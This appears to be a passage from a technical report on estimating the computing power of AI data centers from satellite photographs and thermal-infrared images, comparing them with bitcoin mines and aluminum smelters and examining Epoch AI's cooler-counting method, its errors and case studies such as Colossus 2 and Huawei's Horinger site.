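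The mine would run about 85,000 machines and also reject 300 MW. If the air warms by 20 °C on its way through, the mine needs 12,400 cubic meters of air a second, half as much as the dry coolers need. But all of that air has to pass through the buildings, which takes about 5,000 square meters of intake openings at 2.5 meters a second.

The smelter uses 300 MW to run about 310 cells, which make 570 tonnes of aluminum a day. The metal stores 134 MW of this power as chemical energy, and the site rejects the other 166 MW as heat. About 133 MW of the heat leaves through the walls, tops and bottoms of the cells. The conductors between the cells give off 15 MW, and the hot metal and reaction gas carry the remaining 18 MW.

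The chip, exhaust and roof-air temperatures in the table below are typical values. The density for the mine assumes a 12-meter container with 300 machines. The density for the smelter assumes a cell with a 36-square-meter floor and counts only the heat the cell loses directly.

| | AI cluster, liquid-cooled | Bitcoin mine, air-cooled | Aluminum smelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature | chips at 60–85 °C | chips at 60–85 °C | molten salt at 960 °C |
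| Outlet temperature | coolant at about 55 °C, air 10–30 °C above outdoors | air about 20 °C above outdoors | exhaust gas at 100–150 °C, roof air 10–25 °C above outdoors |
| Heat per square meter of equipment | 200 kW | 35 kW | 12 kW |
| Outdoor equipment | dry coolers or cooling towers, often chillers and generators | fans and air intakes in walls or roofs | roof vents, gas ducts, filters and stacks |
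| Share of input power shed as heat | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | about 55% |
| Steadiness | varies with the computing work | constant, with abrupt shutdowns | constant for months |

The last row counts against Scher and Thiergart's idea of finding data centers by their steady temperature, because the AI cluster may well be the least steady of the three. A smelter has to run day and night, because its molten salt freezes if the power stays off for more than a few hours. Bitcoin mines also run near full capacity around the clock, though Bitdeer says they can switch off thousands of machines in seconds when electricity prices spike. AI data centers average only 60–80% of capacity by Epoch AI's estimate, and Nvidia says their power demand changes with the workload.

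### What changes when a mine becomes an AI hall

Mining companies own large grid connections that AI companies want, and several are converting their sites. Riot's site in Rockdale, Texas, a town where Alcoa used to smelt aluminum, has 700 MW of capacity. Loadline's *Riot Rockdale* (2026) lists five air-cooled buildings there, with about 500 MW in total, and two immersion-cooled buildings, with about 200 MW. Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026) reports that a thermal image of the site shows "rooftop chillers", although air-cooled mines normally have none.

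Riot has two AI tenants at Rockdale and is housing them differently. It refitted existing buildings for the first 25 MW for the chipmaker AMD, finishing in May 2026. The Energy Mag's *Riot Stock Jumps 12% as AMD Deal Anchors Texas AI Data Center* (2026) put the expected cost at $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt. Loadline could not establish whether AMD's computers went into an air-cooled or an immersion-cooled building. This matters to an observer because a former immersion building might already have suitable coolers outside, while an air-cooled one would need new equipment for dense racks.

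The second tenant is an unnamed AI company that has leased 191 MW. Riot Platforms (2026) told investors that it is constructing a new building for this tenant on land already cleared and graded, at $11 to 12 million per megawatt. The first half should be ready in December 2027. The land clearance, foundations and new cooling equipment would be visible in satellite photographs long before the chips arrive. The price difference suggests that refitting a mine is a much smaller job than constructing a new building, although the two figures may not cover the same work.

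Ramboll, an engineering firm, says bitcoin mines typically lack the backup power, cooling and building reliability that AI needs. Backup generator capacity is usually 1.2 to 2 times the computing load, so 250 MW of computing would need 300 to 500 MW of generators, or 100 to 170 units of 3 MW each. Rows of generators would be one of the clearest changes outside a mine converted to AI.

Applied Digital, another company that started in cryptocurrency, also put up new buildings for AI near its existing mining halls at Ellendale, North Dakota. Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center buildout being done in secret location* reports that the company began work on a 430 MW site in the southern United States without naming the town. Its chief executive said it was "not trying to hide anything" and wanted to spare a small community the attention. Withholding an address from the press for a few months is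 much easier than hiding a site of that size from satellites.

### What a monitor can see from above

The smelter should be the easiest of the three to recognize. It has long halls with vents along the roof and ducts that lead to a gas-cleaning plant, but no rows of coolers to match its power supply. An air-cooled mine may also be recognizable by its fan walls or rows of containers. But a monitor can't rule out AI from a lack of outdoor coolers, because air can still cool H100 servers and some of Amazon's data centers have no obvious outdoor fans.

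An immersion-cooled mine is harder to distinguish from an AI data center because both can use the same dry coolers. Chillers and generators would point toward AI, but their absence proves little. An AI site may need few chillers in a cool climate, and may manage without full backup power if it only trains models. Developers regularly save a model's state, so a power cut during training would normally destroy only the work done since the last save, although Bitdeer warns that it can destroy weeks of work. Repeated observations could help, because a site that goes cold whenever electricity is expensive is more likely to be a mine.

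Rack density, the type of chip and the path of the coolant are visible only from inside. A liquid-cooled rack does not always need a water connection to the outdoors. Supermicro, for example, sells 180- and 240-kilowatt units that transfer heat from the chips' coolant directly into the room's air. An inspector could quickly distinguish immersion tanks from cabinets with cold plates. Water-cooled mining machines would be harder to tell from AI servers because their coolant can run at about the same temperature, so the inspector would have to identify the chips.

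## How well can computing power be estimated from cooling equipment in satellite photographs?

If a data center has ordinary outdoor coolers, an analyst can usually estimate its IT power to within a factor of about 1.4. Its computing capacity is harder to estimate because the chips are indoors. Photographs are much less help in finding unannounced sites. Most of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, which counts the coolers outside a building to estimate the power of the computers inside.

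### From fans to megawatts

A data center needs enough coolers for its full load, and its owner has little reason to buy many more, so the capacity of the coolers is a rough guide to how much power the computers can draw.

The analyst first identifies the type of cooler from its shape and fans, since each type needs its own formula. The next step is to count the units and their fans, then measure the fans' diameter and the ground each unit covers. To turn these measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI gathered manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a cooler's capacity from its visible features. For an air-cooled chiller, the formula uses the number of fans. Two more formulas give the power:

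IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The coolers remove heat from power supplies and lighting as well as from the computers. The cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat and lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

Estimating computing power from cooling equipment takes satellite images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less. At 30 centimeters, a 5.5-meter fan spans 18 pixels, and an error of one pixel in its diameter changes its estimated area by 11%. A one-meter fan spans only three pixels, so an analyst may be able to count such fans but can hardly measure them. The Federation of American Scientists finds that 50-centimeter images are enough to identify most equipment at a data center, but that the small fans on chillers generally show up clearly only in images with pixels smaller than 30 centimeters.

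### Checking the method at Omaha

At the Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, Epoch AI's estimate of 210.5 MW comes to about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gives the towers' nominal water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which allows a check. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 15,000 British thermal units an hour, or 4,396 watts:

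144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by 0.6%. But the permit gives a flow of water, and the convention turns it into heat by assuming that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. The same result follows from the flow in metric units, about 9,115 kilograms a second:

9,115 kg/s × 4.19 kJ/kg per °C × 5.56 °C ≈ 212 MW

If the towers cooled that flow by 8 °C instead, they would reject about 305 MW. The check shows that Epoch AI's formula predicts these towers' nominal size very well, but it doesn't show how much heat they reject on any particular day.

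With a cooling overhead between 1 and 1.2, the building's IT power would be 175 to 210 MW. That is plausible for the largest part of the site, since Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts the whole site's IT power at 237 MW.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI has obtained the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and it describes its estimates for those as near-perfect. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The predictions were between 77% and 118% of those values. These results overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI reduced the largest error by tuning the model on the same reference data. Errors at a new site could easily be larger.

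A further analysis found that 80% of IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would be between 71 and 140 MW four times out of five.

In principle the error could be larger still, because a cooler's real capacity can be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it, according to manufacturers' specifications. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, attributes this to fan speed, which an ordinary photograph does not show. Capacity also depends on the weather. At a fixed fan speed and liquid flow, a dry cooler rejects heat roughly in proportion to the difference in temperature between the incoming liquid and the air. If the liquid arrives at 55 °C, the difference is 20 °C on a 35 °C day and 50 °C on a 5 °C day, so the same cooler can reject 2.5 times as much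 heat on the colder day. The method works as well as it does because owners size their coolers for hot weather, and Epoch AI says it has not seen errors as large as a factor of two in practice.

The Federation's study of Colossus 1 in Memphis quotes Epoch AI's estimates for the site as roughly 200 to 500 MW and calls them consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would have been consistent with it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) now gives 340 MW of IT power, or about 410 to 480 MW for the whole facility at the usual peak PUE. The published 300 MW matches what the local utility planned to supply, and the site also has gas turbines.

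Estimates from cooling equipment are precise enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 10 MW site, but not to enforce a limit closely. If a state declared 100 MW of IT power and the estimate from its coolers was 130 MW, the difference would be within the normal error, even though 30 MW could run about 20,000 H100 chips.

### Coolers that analysts misread or cannot see

Misidentifying the type of cooler can distort an estimate far more than miscounting the fans. Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which reject heat without evaporating water.

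The error is large because a cooling tower needs only about 1.6 square meters of fan opening per megawatt, while a dry cooler needs about 10, as noted earlier. Cooling towers with about 2,400 square meters of fan openings could therefore reject 1.5 GW, but dry coolers with the same area could reject only about 240 MW. The mistake was obvious at Fairwater because the result was absurd, but an analyst might well accept an estimate that was wrong by a factor of two.

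Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans outside, so counting fans from above would suggest that they had almost no cooling. Epoch AI leaves these halls out of its cooling model, and an analyst needs permits or company statements instead.

### Testing a company's claim at Colossus 2

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk announced that his company xAI's Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site did not have enough cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* put the cooling at 350 MW.

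Epoch AI's estimates for the site's first cluster imply that 550,000 chips would need about 1,200 MW of IT power. Cooling them would have taken more than three times the coolers' estimated capacity, so the claim would be false even if that capacity estimate were too low by a factor of two.

Epoch AI could compare its photographs with a later filing by SpaceX, which had taken over the site. The filing lists a first cluster of 110,000 chips with about 210 MW of "compute power", a second with 220 MW, and an expansion of more than 400 MW. Epoch AI interprets these figures as server power and adds 14% for other computing equipment. The table shows the history in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), as revised in August.

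| Date | Cooling equipment | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | not yet running |
| October 19, 2025 | capacity consistent with the first cluster | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | first array of dry coolers almost complete, two more apparently under construction | 239 MW |
| April 6, 2026 | first array running, second about half complete | 490 MW |
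| June 15, 2026 | enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

The filing supports Epoch AI's judgment that the site was far below a gigawatt in January. In June, the estimate from cooling equipment was about 90% of the figure based on the filing. The comparison with the filing is better evidence than the tuned comparisons, at least for January, because Epoch AI published its objection before it could have adjusted its model to the filing.

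Cooling capacity is better treated as an upper limit on computing power. In January the site had about 350 MW of cooling but, by Epoch AI's later estimate, only 239 MW of computing, because the new coolers were being installed before the computers they would serve.

Forecasting construction was harder than counting what had already been built. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that the facility would reach 1 GW of total power in February 2026, but by January Epoch AI had moved the date to May. Assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the IT power in the table implies total facility power of 590 to 690 MW in early April and 1.1 to 1.3 GW in mid-June. The May forecast was therefore about right, and the first was at least two months early.

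### Estimating a site in China

Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia is closer to what an international monitor would face, since American permits and company filings can't be used to check estimates there. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish press account of Epoch AI's analysis from November 2026, gives a capacity of 286 MW for four densely cooled buildings, three of them already running. Epoch AI's page for the site gives 216 MW of IT power for the same four buildings once all are running, so the 286 MW is presumably total facility power.

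Epoch AI compared its estimate with the apparent capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 MW, 6% higher than the estimate) and of its backup generators (230 MW, 20% lower). The figures agree well, but all three measure what the site was equipped to handle rather than the power it uses.

The photographs also gave some evidence of whether each building was running. Epoch AI looked for colored fringes on the cooling tower fans. Many satellites record each color of an image a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade appears in a slightly different place in each. Partly from these fringes, Epoch AI judged the first building to be operating in June 2025, and it saw what looked like condensed vapor above the towers the following March. Another building had no vapor in March and still had a crane over it. By May its fans showed the fringes and cars stood outside, so Epoch AI counted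 it as running. Spinning fans are not a measure of the load, and a tower can run without a visible plume.

Epoch AI says the northern part of the campus lacks the cooling capacity typical of AI. This inference is reasonable for Huawei's buildings, because the other two zones have far more cooling, but it would be a weak general rule, given what Amazon's halls can hold.

### From megawatts to chips

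According to the Federation, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from the images.

To estimate the number of chips from IT power, Epoch AI usually reverses the calculation shown earlier for 100,000 H100s. This requires knowing the type of chip, which the image does not show. Epoch AI infers the type from data on which companies own which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale.

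Not knowing which chips a site uses adds more uncertainty than the usual error in estimating its power. If the chips could be as efficient as those at Colossus 2 or as inefficient as those at Horinger, and the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, an estimate of 100 MW of IT power could correspond to anywhere from about 34,000 to 165,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who knows the owner and its suppliers can narrow this range considerably, but a monitor of an undeclared site may know neither.

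Racks may also be empty. Epoch AI counts only about 76% of each building's capacity at Horinger, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone. An owner can also replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI expects Google's Omaha site to grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, while its IT power rises only from 237 to 395 MW. New coolers might reveal the extra power but not the more than fourfold increase in computing.

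Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about estimating power. Epoch AI's estimates of how much power a site could use are useful for most sites with visible coolers. But as Heim and Pilz said, it is still difficult to tell from an ordinary photograph how much power a site actually consumes.

### Finding a site that nobody has announced

All of these estimates began with a known location. Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing. (This is the share the database covered, though Jacobs describes it as the share that remained hidden.) By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. The 46% given earlier, with its wide margin of error, is the estimate for December 3.

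Epoch AI's 46% coverage is not a detection rate. Epoch AI generally leaves out data centers that opened before 2024 and prioritizes large ones, so it could probably find some of the missing 54% if it tried. But the 46% also overstates what photographs alone can find, because Epoch AI relies on company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's databases as well. For example, it learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from the *New York Times*. Its researchers knew which county to search in satellite images, where they saw a large area of freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings by their resemblance to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

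Photographs sometimes lead to a new site. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. But they were already looking in a place where data centers cluster.

Epoch AI distinguishes data centers from warehouses and factories by looking for a combination of outdoor coolers, rows of backup generators and a substation. Any of these can be missing or hard to recognize. In China, for example, the substation is often inside a building. The Federation concludes that optical images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic and their equipment varies between companies and countries. Smaller data centers may sit inside existing commercial or industrial buildings.

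The Federation considers the same images much better for following construction. Its main example is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, the developer, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken before the roof goes on may also show where the rows of racks will stand, which gives a second way to estimate capacity.

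Searching a whole country with sharp images would be expensive for a private group, though not for a government. The Federation gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, photographing all of Inner Mongolia once would cost around $18 million, because it covers about 1.2 million square kilometers. Clouds would spoil some of the images, and someone would have to examine the rest.

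Software could screen the images first, but the Federation says automated detection is still "primarily conceptual". It would need many training images and a reliable way to distinguish data centers from other industry. False alarms would be a problem even with a good classifier. Suppose a country has 500,000 large industrial buildings, 20 of which are undeclared data centers. A classifier that finds 90% of the data centers and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings would produce 18 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones. An intelligence agency could examine 5,000 buildings by eye, but it would need further evidence for those it could not identify.

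Analysts could first look for construction in images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, then decide where to buy sharper ones. The Sentinel-2 images are free and frequent, and their ten-meter pixels are too coarse to show coolers but sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. This would work better for new campuses on open land than for conversions of existing buildings. Colossus 2 started in an existing building, and the first change Epoch AI lists there is the clearing of the land next door.

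## What can a thermal-infrared satellite measure at a cooling plant?

Thermal-infrared satellite images can often show whether outdoor coolers are running, which ordinary photographs rarely do. They are much less useful for estimating how many megawatts of heat a plant rejects, because the satellite measures radiation emitted by surfaces, and moving air or water vapor carries away nearly all of a cooler's heat.

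### What reaches the sensor

A surface emits more infrared radiation the warmer it is, but the amount also depends on emissivity, the ratio of its emission to that of a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Water, soil, asphalt and most paints have emissivities above 0.9. Bare metal can be below 0.3, and it reflects most of the infrared that falls on it. The atmosphere then absorbs part of the radiation on its way up and adds some of its own:

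measured radiation = transmission × (emitted + reflected) + emission from the air

where transmission is the fraction that gets through. Clear air lets most of it through in both thermal-infrared bands, the mid-wave (3 to 5 micrometers) and the long-wave (8 to 14).

Analysts convert the measured radiation into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would give off the same radiation. This can be far from the surface's actual temperature. Suppose a bare metal roof with an emissivity of 0.3 is at 27 °C and reflects a clear night sky that radiates like a surface at −23 °C. Its brightness temperature would be about −5 °C. A painted roof with an emissivity of 0.95 would have a brightness temperature of 25 °C under the same conditions.

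A dark roof in a thermal image does not prove that the building is cold or empty. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* shows a night image of the docks at Birkenhead, taken during test flights of a camera for SatVu, a British company that sells thermal satellite images. The dark shapes in the image are probably buildings with metal roofs, while small lakes look bright because they cool more slowly than the land.

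The camera also measures only outer surfaces. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) describes SatVu's newest satellite as able to show human activity inside a structure, but thermal infrared doesn't pass through a roof, so the camera detects indoor heat only after it conducts to the outer surface. If a hall is 15 °C warmer than the night air, a well-insulated roof leaks about 3 watts per square meter, which warms its outer surface by about 0.2 °C. A thin metal roof without insulation might warm by 5 °C.

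### How little of the heat leaves as radiation

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total power that a square meter of surface radiates:

radiated power = ε × σ × T⁴

Here ε is the emissivity, σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square meter per K⁴, and T is the temperature in kelvins (K). A kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius, but the scale starts at absolute zero, so 300 K is about 27 °C. At that temperature a perfect emitter radiates 459 watts per square meter. For small temperature differences, the slope of the law is more useful:

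extra radiated power ≈ 4 × ε × σ × T³ × temperature difference

Near 300 K, this comes to about 6 watts per square meter for each kelvin.

A bank of dry coolers that rejects 100 MW has about 1,000 square meters of fan openings, by the estimate given earlier, and covers perhaps 3,000 square meters in total. If its upper surfaces are 15 K warmer than their surroundings, they radiate an extra 275 kW, which is less than 0.3% of the rejected heat, and the air carries away the rest.

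A satellite barely detects that warm air, because a gas emits very little at wavelengths where it is transparent. Water vapor emits a little more. In *Apparent temperature dependence on localized atmospheric water vapor*, Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2008) simulated the view through a vapor plume and found that the plume shifted the target's apparent temperature by up to 1 K. A white plume is easier to measure because its droplets are opaque. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* reports that the plume's infrared temperature changed as a reactor shut down.

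### Why a temperature is not a number of megawatts

A thermal image roughly shows how much a dry cooler warms the air, but not how much air is flowing. Two identical rows of coolers that both warm the air by 10 K look alike, even if one runs its fans at half speed and rejects half as much heat.

Cooling towers are harder still. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers* explains that a tower rejects exactly as much heat as the plant puts into it, but the temperature at which it does so depends on the tower's capability and the wet-bulb temperature. A larger tower therefore runs cooler with the same load.

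On the 35 °C day used earlier, with a wet-bulb temperature of 22 °C, a dry cooler would look much warmer than a cooling tower with the same heat load. The air leaving the tower might be at 32 °C and saturated with moisture. Each kilogram of it has absorbed about 46 kilojoules, yet it is 3 °C cooler than the outside air. A dry cooler that warms the outside air by 10 °C removes only 10 kilojoules per kilogram and discharges the air at 45 °C.

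An analyst can estimate the heat a cooling tower rejects from its temperature in a thermal image, but must also know or estimate the weather and the flow of water. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes a program, sponsored by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, that does this. The program starts with an estimated temperature for the water entering the tower, simulates how the water cools and how the air warms and gains moisture, and adjusts the estimate until the simulated temperature matches the one in the image.

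Aleman and Garrett add that towers at sites suspected of weapons work often circulate warm water for long periods with the fans off. The program can calculate how much air buoyancy and wind move through the tower in this case. But an analyst who wrongly assumed that the fans were running would overestimate the airflow, and probably the heat.

The tower's shape causes further errors because the camera looks past the fan and its housing into a deep opening. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009), in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, simulated this view, including the plume, and derived corrections of about 1 to 9 K. In the example above, each kelvin of error changes the estimated heat by about 13%. If the tower looked 9 K too cold, the estimate would be less than a tenth of the heat it actually rejects.

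SatVu, which sells thermal images, says in *First light, real insight* (2026) that they confirm what is running, when, and "at what intensity". That is believable for comparing the same units on similar nights, but converting intensity into megawatts requires a flow rate, which the image does not provide. SatVu's claims about data centers are more modest. One of its executives says in Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* that the images can show when air conditioning comes on, when substations start to emit heat and when water cooling is in use.

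### What fits in a pixel

A pixel averages the radiation from everything inside it. Take 500 square meters of dry coolers, enough for about 17 MW on the estimate above, with surfaces 15 K warmer than their surroundings. A pixel 100 meters wide covers 10,000 square meters, so its temperature rises by

15 K × 500 ÷ 10,000 = 0.75 K

If the coolers straddle two such pixels, the temperature reading in each rises even less. Pixels 3.5 meters wide cover 12.25 square meters each, so the same coolers fill about 40 of them, and most of those show nearly the full 15 K.

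A good sensor can measure a difference of 0.75 K, but ground temperature usually varies by more than that. On a sunny afternoon, a dark roof or a parking lot can easily be 20 K warmer than grass. These differences shrink after sunset but don't disappear. SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes a night image in which Riyadh's roads are still giving off heat. A thousand square meters of asphalt 8 K warmer than the surrounding fields would raise the temperature of a 100-meter pixel by 0.8 K, slightly more than the coolers do.

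Larger sites are easier to detect. Dry coolers for 300 MW might cover 9,000 square meters. In one block that happened to line up with a 100-meter pixel, they would warm that pixel by 13.5 K. Spread in rows across ten pixels, they would warm each by only 1.35 K, which is again within the ordinary range.

### The instruments in orbit

SatVu currently offers the sharpest commercial thermal images. Its first satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023 after six months. SatVu (2026) announced the launch of HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, and SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on June 29. The World Meteorological Organization's database entry, *Satellite*, listed HotSat-2 as operational in July.

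The table compares HotSat-2 with two public instruments and one planned commercial system. Landsat 8 and 9 are American government satellites, and ECOSTRESS is a NASA instrument on the International Space Station. Their figures are nominal. The HotSat-2 figures come from *SatVu*, documentation from the reseller UP42, except for the sensitivity. That figure is for the earlier satellite, HotSat-1, and comes from the European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1*. The last column shows the signal from the 500 square meters of coolers, assuming they lie within as few pixels as possible.

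| Instrument | Band | Pixel | Sensitivity | Revisit | Night images | Signal from coolers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | long-wave, 2 channels | 100 m | about 0.1 K | 8 days for the pair | on request | 0.75 K |
| ECOSTRESS | long-wave, 5 channels | about 70 m | about 0.1 K | 1–5 days, at varying hours | yes | 1.5 K |
| HotSat-2 | mid-wave, 1 channel | 3.5 m | better than 2 K (HotSat-1) | daily | yes | 15 K in about 40 pixels |
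| Osiris (from 2027) | long-wave, 3 channels | 25 m | not announced | daily | yes | 12 K |

SatVu's chief executive told The National that the company's cameras are 30 times as powerful as Landsat's, a figure that matches the ratio of their pixel widths. Landsat is far better at measuring small temperature differences, but SatVu's smaller pixels matter more when the target is a row of coolers.

HotSat-2 is a poor tool for searching large areas. Each image covers 4.5 by 3.5 kilometers, and HotSat-1 could take 200 a day. At that rate, imaging all of Inner Mongolia once would take more than a year, even without clouds, so someone has to suspect a site before the satellite can check it. More satellites would speed up the search. Payload's *SatVu Positions Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* (2026) reports that SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026 and to have its full constellation, with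 up to 20 passes a day, by the end of 2029.

Osiris may suit searches better. It comes from Hydrosat, which sells thermal data mainly for farming and water management. Hydrosat (2026) says the Osiris satellites will image strips 160 to 340 kilometers wide, with the first two due to launch in 2027. The company's two current satellites already image more than 10 million square kilometers a day, which adds up to the world's land area in about two weeks. Other firms are at an earlier stage. ESA's *HiVE's Sky-Bee-1* reports the launch of constellr's first thermal satellite, and Jain (2026), in *We Want To Build A Thermal Intelligence Layer*, describes an Indian test instrument launched on October 2.

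### Mid-wave for hot equipment, long-wave for water

Mid-wave radiation increases steeply with temperature. A surface at 327 °C emits about 185 times as much at 4.6 micrometers as one at 27 °C, but only 12 times as much at 10 micrometers. A generator exhaust or a smelter's hot steel can therefore stand out in a mid-wave image even when it fills only a small part of a pixel. The effect is weaker for data center coolers, which are only slightly warmer than their surroundings.

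The shorter wavelength also allows a smaller telescope. The width of the blur on the ground is roughly

blur = 1.22 × wavelength × altitude ÷ mirror diameter

A satellite 500 kilometers up needs a mirror 0.8 meters wide to keep the blur to 3.5 meters at a wavelength of 4.6 micrometers, and a mirror 1.7 meters wide at 10 micrometers. HotSat-1 weighed only 130 kilograms, according to ESA, so its mirror may well have been smaller than 0.8 meters, which would make its images less sharp than the pixel size suggests.

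Reflected sunlight is the main drawback of the mid-wave band. With the sun overhead, a surface that reflects 10% of the light looks roughly 8 K too warm at 4 micrometers and 2 to 3 K too warm at 4.7. HotSat-1 therefore used 3.7 to 5 micrometers at night and filtered out wavelengths below 4.5 by day.

Measuring water takes more precision, because a discharge may be only a degree or two warmer than the river or lake. Pairs of long-wave channels help by correcting for moisture in the air, which absorbs more at 12 micrometers than at 11. The difference between the two readings shows how much the air has changed them:

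water temperature ≈ T11 + a × (T11 − T12)

where T11 and T12 are the brightness temperatures in the two channels and a is a constant, typically about 2. If the readings are 18 °C and 17 °C, the water is at about 20 °C. The method works well because water has nearly the same high emissivity everywhere. Metal and mixed rooftops do not, so their temperatures are less certain.

HotSat-2 has only one channel, so it can't make this correction by itself. SatVu's *Thermal Imagery* describes a product in which the coldest pixel in each image is zero and higher numbers are warmer. Such an image shows which equipment is warmest, but its numbers can't be compared directly with those from another night. UP42 also sells a version in brightness temperatures, which a monitor would need for comparisons over time.

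### Clouds, sunlight, angle and season

Clouds block both infrared bands and cover more than half of the world's land on average. If each pass had an independent 50% chance of clear sky, five daily passes would give a 97% chance of at least one usable image. But cloudy weather often lasts for days, so the wait can be much longer.

During the day, the sun can heat a roof with several hundred watts per square meter, while the coolers in the example radiate only about 90 watts per square meter more than their surroundings. Wind also cools exposed surfaces. A warm roof at noon is therefore weak evidence of what is happening inside the building.

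The viewing angle matters too. HotSat-1 could look up to 45° to the side, which allowed daily visits, but at that angle its pixels grew from 3.5 to 6.8 meters. The 500 square meters of coolers would then fill about 11 pixels instead of 40, and their radiation would cross about 40% more air. A tower's fan housing may also hide part of the warm opening. But a slanted view can show warm air outlets in a wall, which are invisible from directly above. This could help with buildings like Amazon's standard halls, although a wall 10 meters high would be only one or two pixels tall.

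Cold weather usually improves the contrast. A dry cooler may receive liquid at 55 °C all year, but the ground and air around it are much colder in winter. A cooling tower that looks cooler than the summer air can be clearly warmer than the winter air. However, the fans may turn more slowly in the cold, and ice can interfere with readings of warm water. *Remote Technology Sees Through Ice, Snow and Hot Air*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes researchers who studied a frozen cooling lake because their usual method for estimating a plant's output depended on open water.

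### Why repeated night images are worth more

The hours before dawn are best for measuring a cooling plant's heat, because there is no reflected sunlight and the heat left over from the day has had the most time to fade. HotSat-2 crosses the equator near noon and midnight, so its night images still show some of the day's heat in roads and lakes.

A series of images shows whether the coolers behave like working equipment. A steady temperature difference between a cooler and the air is a better sign of operation than the steady temperature that Scher and Thiergart proposed. If a dry cooler's load and fan speed stay constant, its surface should be about the same number of degrees warmer than the air on a mild night as on a cold one. An idle cooler doesn't stay warmer than the air, and under a clear sky it may be colder. For a cooling tower, the analyst would have to compare the tower's temperature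 with the wet-bulb temperature instead.

Averaging repeated images also helps coarse sensors detect small changes. Suppose the difference between a 100-meter pixel and its neighbors varies randomly by about 1 K from night to night. A rise of 0.75 K could not be distinguished from that variation in a single image. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so with 36 clear nights before the coolers started and 36 after, the error in the measured change would be about 0.24 K, roughly a third of the rise. Landsat would need well over a year to collect those images, even if it took a clear night image on every pass. The change would still show only that something on the ground had become warmer.

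HotSat-2 could show the same coolers clearly in one good night image. An analyst would need more images to tell when the coolers started running, whether they run all night, and whether they go cold when electricity is expensive, as the coolers at a bitcoin mine might.

### What is unknown about classified sensors

Governments may have much better instruments. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites and to share their images only within the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The number of satellites, their pixel size and the area they can search in a day are not public.

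The US Department of Energy launched a demonstration satellite with 20-meter thermal pixels in 2000, so today's classified satellites are presumably sharper. Aleman and Garrett's program shows that an intelligence agency wanted to estimate heat from thermal images of cooling towers, but it doesn't show how well the agency could do so with real satellite images.

Diffraction would limit a satellite with a 2.4-meter mirror, as wide as the Hubble Space Telescope's, to a resolution of about 0.8 meters in the mid-wave infrared and about 2 meters in the long-wave infrared from an altitude of 400 kilometers. That would be enough to tell which fans on a cooling tower have warm air beneath them. The satellite could not see through clouds, though, and because it could not measure airflow, analysts would need other information to convert a temperature into megawatts.

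## What have thermal images of real data centers and nuclear plants shown?

Thermal images have shown that large plants at known locations were running. The best evidence comes from nuclear sites, where analysts have long used warm roofs, warm water and vapor as signs of activity. The evidence for data centers is weaker, and the most widely reported study of their heat probably did not measure waste heat. No one discovered a data center from its heat in any of these cases.

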